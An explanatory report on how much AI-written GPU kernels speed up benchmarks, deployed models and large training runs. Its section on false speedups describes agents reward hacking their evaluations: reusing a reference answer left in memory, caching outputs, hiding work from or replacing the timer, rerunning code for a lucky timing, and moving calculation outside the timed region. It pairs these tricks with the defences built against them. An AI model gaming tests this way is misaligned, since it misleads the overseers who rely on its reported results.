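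### How the baseline sets the multiple

The same kernel can earn very different multiples. Suppose that a new kernel takes 3 milliseconds, and that the other times are as follows (all the figures are invented):

| Baseline | Time | Result for the new kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch | 12 ms | 4.0 times as fast |
| Compiled PyTorch | 6 ms | 2.0 times as fast |
| Production library | 3.3 ms | 1.1 times as fast |
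| Hardware limit | 2 ms | 67% of the maximum speed |

Plain PyTorch usually runs one operation after another, while its compiler can fuse several into one kernel. One Stanford kernel, which combined a convolution with the two operations after it, ran 2.90 times as fast as plain PyTorch but only 1.89 times as fast as compiled PyTorch. Compiled PyTorch isn't always harder to beat, because compiling adds overhead that matters for small kernels. On KernelBench's single operations, the model DeepSeek R1 beat plain PyTorch on 12% of tasks but compiled PyTorch on 38%.

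Plain PyTorch already calls an expert-written library for common operations such as matrix multiplication, which helps explain why the Stanford kernel gained only 1% there. Unusual combinations of operations often have no such library kernel, so an agent has more room to speed them up.

SOL-ExecBench uses a stronger baseline than plain PyTorch. NVIDIA's agents optimized each PyTorch program using only PyTorch and standard Python packages, and NVIDIA has not released the results. The 4.40 is therefore the speedup over code that AI had already improved without custom kernels. Qu and colleagues measured a speedup of 11.2 over compiled PyTorch on their own machines, compared with 4.47 on the benchmark's basis. They attribute the gap to compiled PyTorch taking 2.11 times as long as NVIDIA's baseline and to their chips' higher clock speed, which made their timings look 1.19 times as fast. Multiplying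 4.47 by both factors gives 11.2.

Neither figure compares the kernels with the best production code, which is the baseline in the benchmark FastKernels. Qu and colleagues plan to test their kernels in software that serves models to users, but they expect smaller gains there because such software already uses tuned kernels.

The hardware limit is the only baseline in the table that better software can't move. Lin and colleagues calculate it from the work a problem requires and the chip's specifications:

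limit time = max(arithmetic operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

According to *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool for this calculation, the limit on KernelBench is on average 4.3 times as fast as plain PyTorch for single operations, 21.6 times for sequences of operations and 54.6 times for whole networks. A tenfold speedup would therefore be impossible on a typical single operation but would leave most of the possible gain unused on a typical network. Lin and colleagues tested agents' kernels and found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit.

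SOL-ExecBench's score combines the limit with the baseline:

score = (T_b − T_limit) / ((T_k − T_limit) + (T_b − T_limit))

T_b is the baseline's time and T_k is the kernel's. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. With compiled PyTorch as the baseline, the hypothetical kernel above would score (6 − 2) / ((3 − 2) + (6 − 2)) = 0.8.

The baseline still affects this score. Qu and colleagues' kernels score 0.82 on single operations, where they run 4.0 times as fast as the baseline and the limit is about 10 times. They score higher, 0.91, on problems that use low-precision numbers, where they run 9.2 times as fast and the limit is about 38 times. Yet they reach only 24% of the maximum speed on the low-precision problems, compared with roughly 40% on single operations.

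### When a few speedups are huge

The reported speedup also depends on which average is used. Suppose three kernels each take one second, and new versions run 1, 2 and 500 times as fast. The arithmetic mean of these speedups is 168, the geometric mean (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 500) is 10, and the median is 2. The total time falls from 3 seconds to 1.502, so the whole job runs about twice as fast.

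Researchers usually report average speedups as geometric means because one extreme result has less influence than in an arithmetic mean, and because a doubling and a halving cancel out. Qu and colleagues' largest speedup was 1,062 times, on one of the 209 problems. That result alone would add 5.1 to an arithmetic mean, but it raises the geometric mean only from about 4.3 to 4.40. The median speedup was 3.78. Thirty-nine kernels ran at least 10 times as fast as the baseline, and two ran slower.

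Even a geometric mean doesn't predict how much faster a model will run, because it weights every problem equally, regardless of how much of the model's running time the operation takes. Anthropic's 399 is the best result on a single task, not an average.

### False speedups

Agents sometimes score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system used evolutionary search to write kernels, and Sakana reported speedups of up to about 100 times. Qu and colleagues recount that a user on X soon traced one such result to "hacking the eval script".

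The problem was reused memory. A test might run the reference program first, leaving the correct answer in the GPU's memory. If the new kernel then receives the same block of memory for its output, the answer is already there, so a kernel that calculates almost nothing can pass the check and appear extremely fast. Sakana acknowledged the exploit and made its tests stricter, and its researchers later published a paper on more robust kernel benchmarks.

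Lin and colleagues found many other tricks when they ran agents on SOL-ExecBench. They flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions and built defences against what they saw:

| False speedup | Defence in SOL-ExecBench |
|---|---|
| Reusing the reference's answer | Prepare reference answers separately and run each submission in its own process |
| Calculating in 16 bits when the task needs 32 | Set the allowed error from repeated runs of the reference |
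| Saving an output and returning it during timing | Copy the inputs and change their memory addresses before every timed run |
| Skipping the work after passing one check | Check correctness several times on new random inputs |
| Returning a placeholder that calculates only when the test inspects it | Accept only ordinary, completed outputs |
| Moving work to a thread or GPU queue that the timer misses | Count threads and ban extra queues |
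| Replacing the timer | Check that the timing functions are unchanged |

Some cases are hard to spot. In one, a program recorded a series of GPU operations to replay them quickly. The first run calculated the right answer and passed the check, but the recording missed the kernel, so every timed replay did nothing. NVIDIA therefore also has a language model inspect the code of every submission, and people review any kernel that might become a new baseline.

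Whether lower precision counts as cheating depends on the evaluation. KernelBench allows it if the answer stays within the tolerance, and the Stanford convolution gained part of its speed by using 16-bit arithmetic while PyTorch used 32-bit. SOL-ExecBench also allows it, but under tighter tolerances. Qu and colleagues were stricter and banned plain 16-bit arithmetic on problems that declare 32-bit numbers.

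A kernel can also pass the tests without exploiting flaws in them and still fail on other inputs. On one problem, Qu and colleagues' fastest early kernel ran 5.7 times as fast as the baseline, but its rounding errors grew too large on some input sizes outside the benchmark. A safer version ran 4.2 times as fast, and later kernels built on it reached 15.2 times. Their final kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines. People can't check kernels that long as fast as agents write them, so the evidence that they are correct comes from tests.

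Timing noise can also produce a false record. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58, which is 1.4% slower. SOL-ExecBench reduces noise by fixing the chip's clock speed, clearing its cache and averaging three sets of 50 timed runs. In a separate Anthropic test on training code, Mythos Preview moved the calculation outside the timed section, and Anthropic excluded such runs from its scores.

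The hardware limit is another check because a kernel that appears to beat it has probably skipped some work or exposed an error in the limit. Hari and colleagues combined this test with a language model that reviews the code. They found that without this filtering, their reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high. Qu and colleagues also cite KernelBench-Verified, a stricter re-evaluation from 2026, in which the best model's average speedup on KernelBench fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is a slowdown.

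### Measurements limited the search more than agents did

A kernel can be timed reliably only when nothing else is running on the GPU, so measurements are scarce when many agents share the machines. Early in Qu and colleagues' run, agents had reserved every GPU and about five requests were waiting for each, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Agents were holding GPUs while their code compiled on CPUs and while command-line sessions took 12 to 15 seconds to start.

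Qu and colleagues compiled code before reserving a GPU, cut the start-up time to milliseconds and made profiling optional. The number of candidates tested per hour rose 3.6 times on the same GPUs, and about 98% of the candidates were still correct. Adding agents before these changes would probably have lengthened the queues, but the team never tested this by varying the number of agents. They made several changes at once, so they can't say how much each contributed.

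A second experiment supports their explanation. Qu and colleagues compared their controlling agent with a fixed formula for choosing which kernel to improve next. The agent had the better result on 35 of 38 problems after equal time, but on only 15 when they compared equal numbers of candidates. It made 2.4 times as many correct attempts in the same time because it kept all its workers busy, while the formula often left some idle.

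More attempts don't guarantee a better result. In a small early trial with unequal budgets, OpenAI's Codex produced four to seven times as many candidates as its rivals but did not win. Using more agents can help when one gets stuck. *KernelArc* (2026) reports that on one SOL-ExecBench problem, a single agent stalled at a score of 0.44, while a group of agents with different strategies reached 0.55, just above the baseline. Qu and colleagues' much larger search ended slightly below the baseline on the same problem.

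Faster testing also brings diminishing returns. Across all 235 problems, the first 2% of the candidates that Qu and colleagues tested produced 81% of the total improvement in score. Later gains were small, though they often decided who came first on a problem.

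## What is left of a kernel speedup inside a whole model

A faster kernel affects AI research only when it runs inside a model, alongside unchanged code. The clearest public measurement from training comes from AlphaEvolve, which Google uses in its own systems. Researchers have published many more tests on inference, and in most of them the whole model gains little of the kernel's speedup.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

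In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Google used it to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini by changing how the matrices are split into tiles, as in autotuning. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the needs of neighbouring operations, so Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing a size for each shape. AlphaEvolve found a better rule, which made the kernel 23% faster on average. Google DeepMind reports that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

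Together, the two figures give the share of training time that the kernel used to take. Call that share p. The new kernel needs 1/1.23 = 0.813 of its old time, so it saves 0.187 of p:

p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

p = 0.01 / 0.187 = 0.053

The kernel therefore took about 5.3% of training time. An infinitely fast version would save only that 5.3%, making training 1.06 times as fast. AlphaEvolve has already achieved about a fifth of that saving. A second 23% speedup of the same kernel would save only 0.8%, because the kernel now takes 4.4% of a slightly shorter run.

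This estimate is rough, since the true share could be anywhere from 2.7% to 8% if Google rounded the saving to the nearest percent. The calculation also counts only the kernel time that added to total training time, and the kernel may have run for longer in parallel with other work. Matrix multiplication took 67% of GPU time in AMD's training profile, so AlphaEvolve probably improved only one of several kernels that multiply matrices in Gemini.

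AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%, but Google did not report the resulting speedup for a whole model. In AMD's profile, a speedup of that size would save 1.8% of GPU time if it applied only to the forward pass of attention, and 6.6% if it applied to the backward pass as well.

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity by placing each job where it will leave a better balance of free memory and processor time. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are partly idle. Google measured the 0.7% across all its data centres after deployment, so it doesn't need to be reduced further under Amdahl's law. But the recovered capacity isn't necessarily on the chips that train models.

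Google also saved engineering time, because optimizing a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. In its May 2026 update, Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as a core part of its infrastructure. In two days, the agent found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also proposed a circuit for Google's next generation of TPUs. The update has no new figure for Gemini's training time.

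It does report larger gains at other companies. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and the software company Schrödinger made training and inference about four times as fast for models that predict the forces between atoms. These speedups are for whole jobs and are far larger than Gemini's 1%. One likely reason is that Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's training code heavily. Klarna's model also improved in quality, which suggests that the agent changed more than the model's kernels.

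### The FastKernels test

*FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far of how kernel speedups carry over to whole models. Its 384 tasks come from 47 model architectures, including language models, image generators, object detectors and recommenders, and range from single operations to complete layers and whole models. The baseline for each task is the production kernel, the one that existing software for running the model already uses. For most language models, that software is vLLM.

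Five agents worked on the kernels of 11 of these models for a total of about 6,900 agent-hours. Two were the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Two others, KDA and AKO, wrap Claude in extra steps such as planning and review. The fifth, Dr. Kernel, uses a small model trained specifically to write kernels. When tested in isolation, the kernels and layers produced by the other four agents ran on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the production versions.

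The researchers then put the successful kernels into the 11 models and ran real requests. Each agent had produced two sets of kernels, which made 110 deployments. Only 22 ran correctly without changes, and 10 of those used KDA's kernels. Removing the kernels that caused failures raised the number of valid deployments to 82, but the average end-to-end speedup was 0.96 to 1.25 times, depending on the agent and the set. These averages exclude models that still gave wrong answers.

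Language-model serving (running a model to answer requests) stayed within 6% of the production speed. Ordinary software updates can achieve as much. On the same type of GPU, the median model's throughput rose by 7% between vLLM's March and July 2026 releases. One large model that handles both images and text did better, running 14% faster with KDA's kernels.

The kernel-level averages are so much higher partly because they aren't weighted by how much time each layer takes in a real model, and partly because a few results were extreme. Claude Code, for example, made one large block of the object detector YOLOv10 run 30 times as fast in isolation. The averages also include layers that later failed inside the models.

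All of these tests measure inference. That covers a good deal of research work, including evaluating models, generating rollouts for reinforcement learning, writing synthetic training data and running research agents. Training also needs a backward pass and an optimizer step, and large training runs need far more communication between chips, so FastKernels provides only indirect evidence about training.

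### Small shares of running time

Amdahl's law explains part of the loss. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) profiled seven workloads and separated the time spent in expert-written matrix multiplication, attention and convolution kernels from the time spent in smaller operations, such as normalization, that agents can more easily speed up. The last column below is the speedup of the whole workload if those smaller operations took no time.

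| Workload | Share agents can reach | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model, inference | 8.9% | 1.10 |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 16.1% | 1.19 |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, inference | 16.8% | 1.20 |
| DLRM (recommender), training | 41.9% | 1.72 |
| ResNet-50 (image network), inference | 46.1% | 1.86 |
| ResNet-50, training | 55.3% | 2.24 |
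| DLRM, inference | 58.2% | 2.39 |

The share is smallest for the largest language model because its larger matrix multiplications take up more of the time. In the 14-billion-parameter training test, another 18.2% of the time went to the optimization step, which was already running as fast as the GPU's memory allowed. Moving the step's 88 gigabytes should take about 59 milliseconds, and the step took 56.

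Real gains would be well below the maximum. Agarwal and colleagues estimate a realistic saving of 2.4% in the training test, using the success rate and typical speedup they measured on recommender kernels. Based on their results for general operations, where the 37% of kernels that beat the baseline had a median speedup of 1.235 times, the saving would be about 1.1%.

Their method treats the expert-written kernels as impossible to improve, which is too pessimistic. AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication that experts had already tuned. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), Oliaro, Lee and colleagues guided an agent with short questions, such as whether a measured gain was only noise. The agent's attention kernels ran 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 across a wide range of tests, and 1.10 times as fast on cases taken from SOL-ExecBench.

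The benefit of such a kernel depends on attention's share of the work. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, estimated the shares from inference traces on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators at the Chinese company Alibaba. Among the 30 operations in their benchmark, one attention operation took 36% of the time, and the top five took 64%. If attention took 36% of a model's time, making it 1.10 times as fast would speed up the model by about 3%, and making it 1.46 times as fast would speed it up by about 13%. These figures are only illustrative, because Alibaba's chips and workloads differed from those used to test the new kernels.

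The traces also showed that agents were weakest on the operations that mattered most. Claude Opus 4.7 typically reached 21% of the hardware's maximum speed on operations limited by memory speed, but less than 1% on those limited by arithmetic, which include most of the heaviest operations. GPT-5.5 scored only slightly higher than Opus when every operation counted equally, but almost twice as high when operations were weighted by running time.

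None of the six agents that Yang and colleagues tested beat the production kernel on the typical operation. Opus came closest, at 0.99 times that kernel's speed, while GPT-5.5 reached 0.85 and the others 0.12 to 0.33. The agents had to write in FlyDSL, a programming language that barely appears in their training data, which made the test harder. The researchers then built an agent with a library of reference kernels and expert advice. In a case study, it beat the production kernels on both attention operations they tried.

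### Kernels that fail inside the model

Even a kernel that takes a large share of the time saves nothing if it won't run. In the FastKernels deployments, Oliaro and colleagues identified why 245 kernels had to come out, counting a kernel again for each model and set in which it failed:

| Cause | Kernels removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed on real inputs | 127 | 52% |
| Conflicted with the compiler | 84 | 34% |
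| Gave wrong outputs | 27 | 11% |
| Hung or failed to load | 7 | 3% |

The crashes came mainly from input shapes missing from the isolated tests. When a model serves requests, the number of tokens it processes together changes from step to step. The researchers recorded 12.4 million calls to the models' operations, which included about 87,700 distinct cases. Testing them all would have taken too long, so the isolated benchmark used 582, including the smallest, median and largest for most operations. A kernel could pass those tests and still crash on a size in between.

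The compiler conflicts arose because production software usually compiles a model instead of running its Python code line by line. PyTorch's compiler first traces the code to build a graph of the operations. Some agents wrote kernels as external C++ functions that the compiler couldn't trace. Others wrote kernels that only accepted a fixed number of inputs, although the compiled model needed to handle different numbers. Both kinds worked when a test called them directly.

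The isolated tests could also miss wrong outputs. With one set of kernels that had passed every check, the image generator FLUX produced pictures containing only texture. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM4LLM* how such tests can also miss a memory error. A kernel that reads slightly beyond the end of its data may run without crashing in a small test, where the neighbouring memory is also in use. In a full model, the same read can reach forbidden memory and crash the program.

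Kernels can also fail in combination. A complete layer calls smaller operations such as attention and normalization. In the first FastKernels campaign, agents optimized each layer while it used the production versions of those operations. When the agents' own versions replaced them, 26 of 71 successful layers (37%) stopped giving correct answers, including 13 of Codex's 18. Other layers lost speed, including Claude Code's YOLOv10 block, whose speedup fell from 30.3x to 7.2x.

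Agents can reduce this problem by finishing the small operations first and then writing each layer to use them. In a second campaign, agents that worked this way produced 80 correct layers, compared with 45 before. The average speedup of whole models rose from 1.15× to 1.25× for AKO and from 0.96× to 1.10× for Codex. But the other three agents' overall scores, which combine speed, correctness and the share of models that worked, fell slightly.

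Careful checking mattered more than kernel speed in the final ranking. KDA uses the same Claude model as Claude Code and adds a planning stage and a second model as reviewer. Claude Code's layers were 4.74 times as fast as the production versions in isolation, and KDA's were 3.05 times as fast. But KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models after repairs, while Claude Code's first set worked in six, and KDA's overall score was three times as high. Better agents could eliminate many of these failures, though they would still face the limits set by running time.

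### Kernels that slow down the code around them

A kernel can run correctly and still slow other parts of the model. Chen, Wang and Fang (2026), in *When a Faster Kernel Doesn't Speed Up Serving*, traced such a case at AMD. They were serving the language model Kimi-K2.5 on eight GPUs and switched its cache, which stores results from earlier tokens for attention to reuse, from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. This halved the data the attention kernel had to read and cut the time per call from 0.190 to 0.125 milliseconds.

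This kernel's operation took only about 0.02% of GPU time, so the change saved 94 milliseconds out of roughly 1.2 million. But the model still calculated new cache entries as 16-bit numbers, which the software had to convert to 8-bit before storing. A different attention kernel, which processes incoming text, could read only 16-bit numbers, so the software had to convert the whole stored history back in every layer each time the model processed more incoming text. The conversions took 8,594 milliseconds, about 90 times what the faster kernel had saved.

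Total GPU time rose by 961 milliseconds, or 0.08%, because the rest of the work took less time in the second run. That reduction may have had nothing to do with the new format, since the second run also made about 1% fewer calls to the main kernels. Without the reduction, the new format would have added about 0.7% to total GPU time. Developers of the serving software later removed the conversion on reading, which had caused three-quarters of the extra time. Amdahl's law applies only if everything outside the improved part stays the same, and here it did not.

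A kernel can also run at a different speed inside a model than it does in isolation. Zeng and colleagues tested a convolution kernel that was faster than the original in isolation but made the complete image network slower. In the isolated test, the data came from main memory, and the new kernel avoided much of the delay in fetching it. Inside the network, the previous layer had just produced the data, so it was still in the chip's fast cache and the original kernel no longer had that delay.

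Very large local speedups can disappear for similar reasons, or because the isolated test used a weak baseline. One kernel from Poddar and colleagues ran 610 times as fast in isolation, but the full program only matched the speed of compiled PyTorch.

### Where more of the gain survived

The largest end-to-end speedups in FastKernels were 2.2 times for YOLOv10, 1.7 times for OpenFold3 (which predicts protein structures), and 1.5 times for GLA (a language model with an unusual form of attention). In these models, the rewritten kernels accounted for most of the running time.

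They had probably also received less engineering attention than mainstream language models. While building the benchmark, Oliaro and colleagues rewrote each model and compared it with the best existing software. Most of their rewrites of mainstream models ran at about the same speed as that software, but their rewrite of GLA had 1.44 times the throughput before any agent had worked on it. Researchers who work with new architectures may therefore gain more from agents than companies that serve established ones.

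For YOLOv10, the speedup depends on how the model is used. Its throughput on large batches of images rose by a factor of at most 1.32, so most of the improvement came from a shorter wait for individual results. A shorter wait would help a robot reacting to a camera, but a researcher evaluating the model on thousands of stored images would get a speedup much closer to 1.32.

LLM4LLM tries to avoid the gap between isolated and real performance by optimizing kernels inside the model. It profiles a real inference script and picks the parts that take the most time. It treats reading a prompt and generating each new token as separate tasks, because a kernel that suits one may be useless for the other. An agent writes candidate kernels, and the system keeps one only if the complete model still works and runs faster.

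All ten language models in the test sped up, by an average of 3.91 times on NVIDIA's A100 GPU and 6.98 times on the newer H100. These end-to-end speedups are much larger than those in FastKernels, but the baseline was plain PyTorch. The four ordinary transformers sped up by an average of about 2.2 times on the A100 and 2.5 times on the H100. Models with other designs raised the overall averages, including a small version of Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention, which sped up 33-fold.

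Plain PyTorch runs Mamba very inefficiently. On the A100, a version with 130 million parameters took 626 milliseconds, and a version more than 20 times larger took only 959. Most of the small model's time must therefore have gone to overhead rather than arithmetic. Zeng and colleagues' kernels were competitive with hand-written ones for attention and for Mamba's main operation in some settings but slower in others, so a team that already used the hand-written kernels would gain far less than the headline figures.

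Other developers now have agents improve the whole serving system. *A2Optimizer* (2026) describes agents that can change settings and code anywhere in the system, as long as each change makes the whole system faster. After each accepted change, the agents look for the new bottleneck. This deals with the problem that a kernel takes a smaller share of the total time as it gets faster, because the agents move on once something else takes more time.

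### Kernels that make a chip usable

Meta uses *KernelEvolve* to write training and inference kernels for recommendation models on NVIDIA, AMD and its own MTIA chips, a benefit that none of these speedups capture. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports kernels up to 17 times as fast as their PyTorch baselines. This is a local speedup, but the DLRM profile suggests that recommenders offer agents more room for speedups than language models do.

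A kernel that accounts for little of a model's arithmetic can still affect where the model runs. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare raw data, such as sorting numbers into ranges. If an MTIA chip lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate servers and send it across the network.

In one production test with separate servers, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 97 milliseconds, compared with 61 milliseconds when the program making the request prepared the data itself and called the MTIA chips directly. Not all of the difference came from the missing kernels, but the extra network traffic alone added 10 to 20 milliseconds, a large part of the 100 milliseconds Meta allows for ranking an advertisement.

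Writing a missing kernel by hand takes an expert two to eight weeks for each type of chip, and Meta's engineers sometimes have to delay a new model until the kernels exist. When an agent can write them in hours, researchers can try a new operation or move to a new chip weeks earlier, even if the finished model runs no faster.

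## Where the time goes in a large training run

The chips in a large training run spend part of their time calculating and the rest of it exchanging data, waiting for one another or restarting after a failure. Faster kernels mainly shorten the calculation, so how much they speed up the whole run depends on the share of time spent calculating.

Even within a single layer, an operation's share of the arithmetic can be very different from its share of the running time. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) profiled the training of one layer of BERT. Matrix multiplications and similar operations made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. The other operations took the remaining 39% because they had to move a lot of data to and from memory. If matrix multiplication had taken no time at all, the layer would have run at most 2.6 times as fast.

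### One training step

A step starts with loading data, but text takes up so little space that it is easy to load during the previous step's calculation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a run that processed 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. Each GPU processed an average of about 2,000 tokens per second, or 8 kilobytes per second at four bytes per token. Reflection's software reads ahead with 16 threads and keeps a buffer of 500 elements.

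Images and video are more likely to cause stalls. *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning software that sent all data through one controlling machine. Data moved between machines at about 0.015 gigabytes a second, so a gigabyte of video would take over a minute to transfer, and a faster GPU kernel would not shorten that delay.

*Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) profiled the training of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on eight AMD GPUs. The backward pass took the most time, followed by the forward pass. Matrix multiplications outside attention took about 60% of the time in these two passes.

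The weight update took little time in that test, but it took 18.2% of the time in the 14-billion-parameter test by Agarwal and colleagues. The update's work depends on the number of weights, not the amount of text, so its share of the time shrinks as each step processes more text.

Large models also need communication, because no single chip can hold them. Engineers usually combine several ways of dividing the work:

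- Data parallelism gives each group of chips different text, and the groups then combine their gradients.
- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer across chips.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass results along like an assembly line.
- Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small networks, called experts, on different chips.

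*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, measured how much time all four took. The team trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Before the team optimized the code, communication took 52.2% of all kernel time. Some of this was waiting, because chips spent much of the pipeline communication time stalled until another stage sent its results.

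Communication also became the main bottleneck when a Swiss project scaled the training of its Apertus model to 4,096 GPUs, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). The software was sending many small messages, and combining them reduced the delay.

A kernel can slow communication between GPUs as well as calculation. In the Beam run, the kernel for RMSNorm, which rescales a layer's values, occupied so much of each GPU that the communication kernels running alongside it had to wait. Reflection switched to a faster version that left room for them, and the whole step took 10% less time, a speedup of 1.11. Profiling the kernel's running time alone would not have shown the full gain, because the new version also sped up the code around it. Some fast kernels have the opposite effect and slow down the surrounding code.

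### Waiting for the slowest machine

Chips must synchronize many times in each step, so one slow worker, called a straggler, can hold up thousands of others. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs. They simulated each job twice, once as it had actually run and once with every operation taking a typical time for its kind, and compared the results.

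Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours, so without them the same GPUs could have done about 1.12 times as much work. The worst 1% of jobs wasted at least 45% of their GPU-hours.

Software that divided the work unevenly caused delays more often than faulty machines, which were rarely the cause. The slowest 3% of workers explained more than half the delay in only 1.7% of the affected jobs. One source of the unevenness was text length, because attention takes far longer on one text of 32,000 tokens than on 32 texts of 1,000. Another was Python's garbage collector, which pauses a program to free memory and can do so at different times on different machines. Reflection avoids these staggered pauses by making every machine collect garbage at the same time, once every 50 steps.

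Lin and colleagues found that the most common cause of slowdowns was the last stage of the pipeline, which calculates the model's predictions and error as well as running its own layers. In one job with nine layers per stage, this extra calculation took more than nine times as long as running one layer.

Such imbalances change how much a faster kernel speeds up training. Take a simplified forward pass with four stages of nine layers each, where each layer takes one unit of time and the final calculation takes nine. The first three stages each take 9 units and the last takes 18, so the last stage limits the pipeline's speed. Doubling the speed of every layer cuts the last stage to 13.5 units, a speedup of 1.33, and so does doubling the speed of the final calculation alone.

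Yet the layers take up 80% of the total calculation time and the final calculation only 20%. Amdahl's formula would have given overall speedups of 1.67 for doubling the speed of the layers and 1.11 for doubling the speed of the final calculation. If the final calculation was just as easy to improve, an agent that chose its targets by total GPU time would have started with the wrong kernel.

### The ceiling set by MFU

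Model FLOP utilization (MFU) puts a limit on all these gains together. It is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into calculations the model requires:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak rate per chip)

Training takes about six operations per token for each weight used, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for any one token, so each token needs about 140 billion operations. Each of Reflection's GPUs can do at most 2,250 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, enough for about 16,000 tokens a second. At full speed, the run's model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of that peak used for these operations, was 21%, or about 3,400 tokens per GPU per second.

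Perfect code would bring MFU to 100%, so the largest possible speedup is 1/MFU. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gives an MFU of 38 to 43%. At an MFU of 40%, perfect code on the same chips, with the same model and precision, would run 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. For Beam at full speed, the largest possible speedup is 4.8 times.

Reaching this limit would require perfect kernels, hiding all communication, loading and waiting behind calculation, and running every chip at its peak clock speed, which power limits often prevent. Kurzynski and colleagues found that reduced clock speed was the largest reason why matrix multiplication and attention fell short of the theoretical maximum. Software can affect clock speed too. A newer version of the code that divides the model among GPUs let them run at clock speeds 20 to 25% higher on about the same power, perhaps because it used memory more steadily. But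 if power limits held a chip to 80% of its peak clock speed, the maximum speedup at 40% MFU would be 2x instead of 2.5x.

Lower precision raises the ceiling because chips can perform more operations per second on smaller numbers. A changed model can also raise it by needing fewer operations per token. Both changes fit into one formula:

maximum speedup = (new peak rate / old peak rate) × (old operations per token / new operations per token) / old MFU

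Suppose a run has an MFU of 40%. Moving all its arithmetic to a format with twice the peak rate raises the maximum speedup from 2.5x to 5x, and halving the operations per token raises it again to 10x. In practice, some of the work has to stay at higher precision. Reflection trained Beam mostly with 16-bit numbers but used 32-bit numbers for the optimizer, the choice of experts and the running sum that passes between layers. A model that uses half the operations per token may also need more tokens to reach the same quality, which would cancel part of the gain.

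Changing the model along with the code can speed up training. At Meta, Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026, *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*) adapted recommendation models to AMD's chips, chose kernels with a mathematical model of performance, and used AI agents to optimize kernels. Training throughput rose by up to 1.5 times compared with simply moving the old models over.

MFU can be low even when the code is efficient. Reflection's MFU fell to 7.7% when it trained Beam on texts of up to 512,000 tokens, but Reflection's MFU formula leaves out the core arithmetic of attention, which was about 2% of the total in the main run and is a much larger share on very long texts. A mixture-of-experts model may also have a lower MFU than an ordinary model and still train faster, because it needs much less arithmetic per token.

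### Failures and restarts

MFU describes a run while it is working. To survive failures, a run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume. After a failure, it goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. *LayerCheck* (2026) measures the cost with a ratio:

effective training time ratio = training time / (training time + checkpoint time + recovery time)

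Reflection uses a similar measure called goodput, the share of total time spent on steps that the final model keeps. Beam's goodput was 77.0%, so about 5 of the 21.9 days added nothing to the final model. The company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, and the other 3.3 days went to 103 recoveries and the work they undid.

In a typical recovery, 9.7 minutes passed before the first new step. If every recovery had taken that long, they would have totaled only 17 hours, so most of the loss must have come from slower recoveries and repeated steps. Training also took about another 50 minutes to return to 95% of its normal MFU. These slow periods lowered average MFU from 21% to 18%. After multiplying 18% by the goodput, the run turned only about 14% of its chips' peak capacity into lasting progress.

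Fixing such problems can speed up a run more than a good kernel can. For the last fifth of the steps, Reflection adjusted its alerts, checkpoint schedule and hardware fault detection, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. That increase alone made the run progress 1.26 times as fast.

Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unplanned. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites the 419 figure for 16,000 GPUs, which works out to about one every three hours. Beam recovered about every five hours on fewer than half as many GPUs. If failures grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, a run on 100,000 would stop every 17 to 30 minutes, which is less time than Beam needed to get back to full speed. Runs of that size need much faster recovery or ways to keep going when some machines fail.

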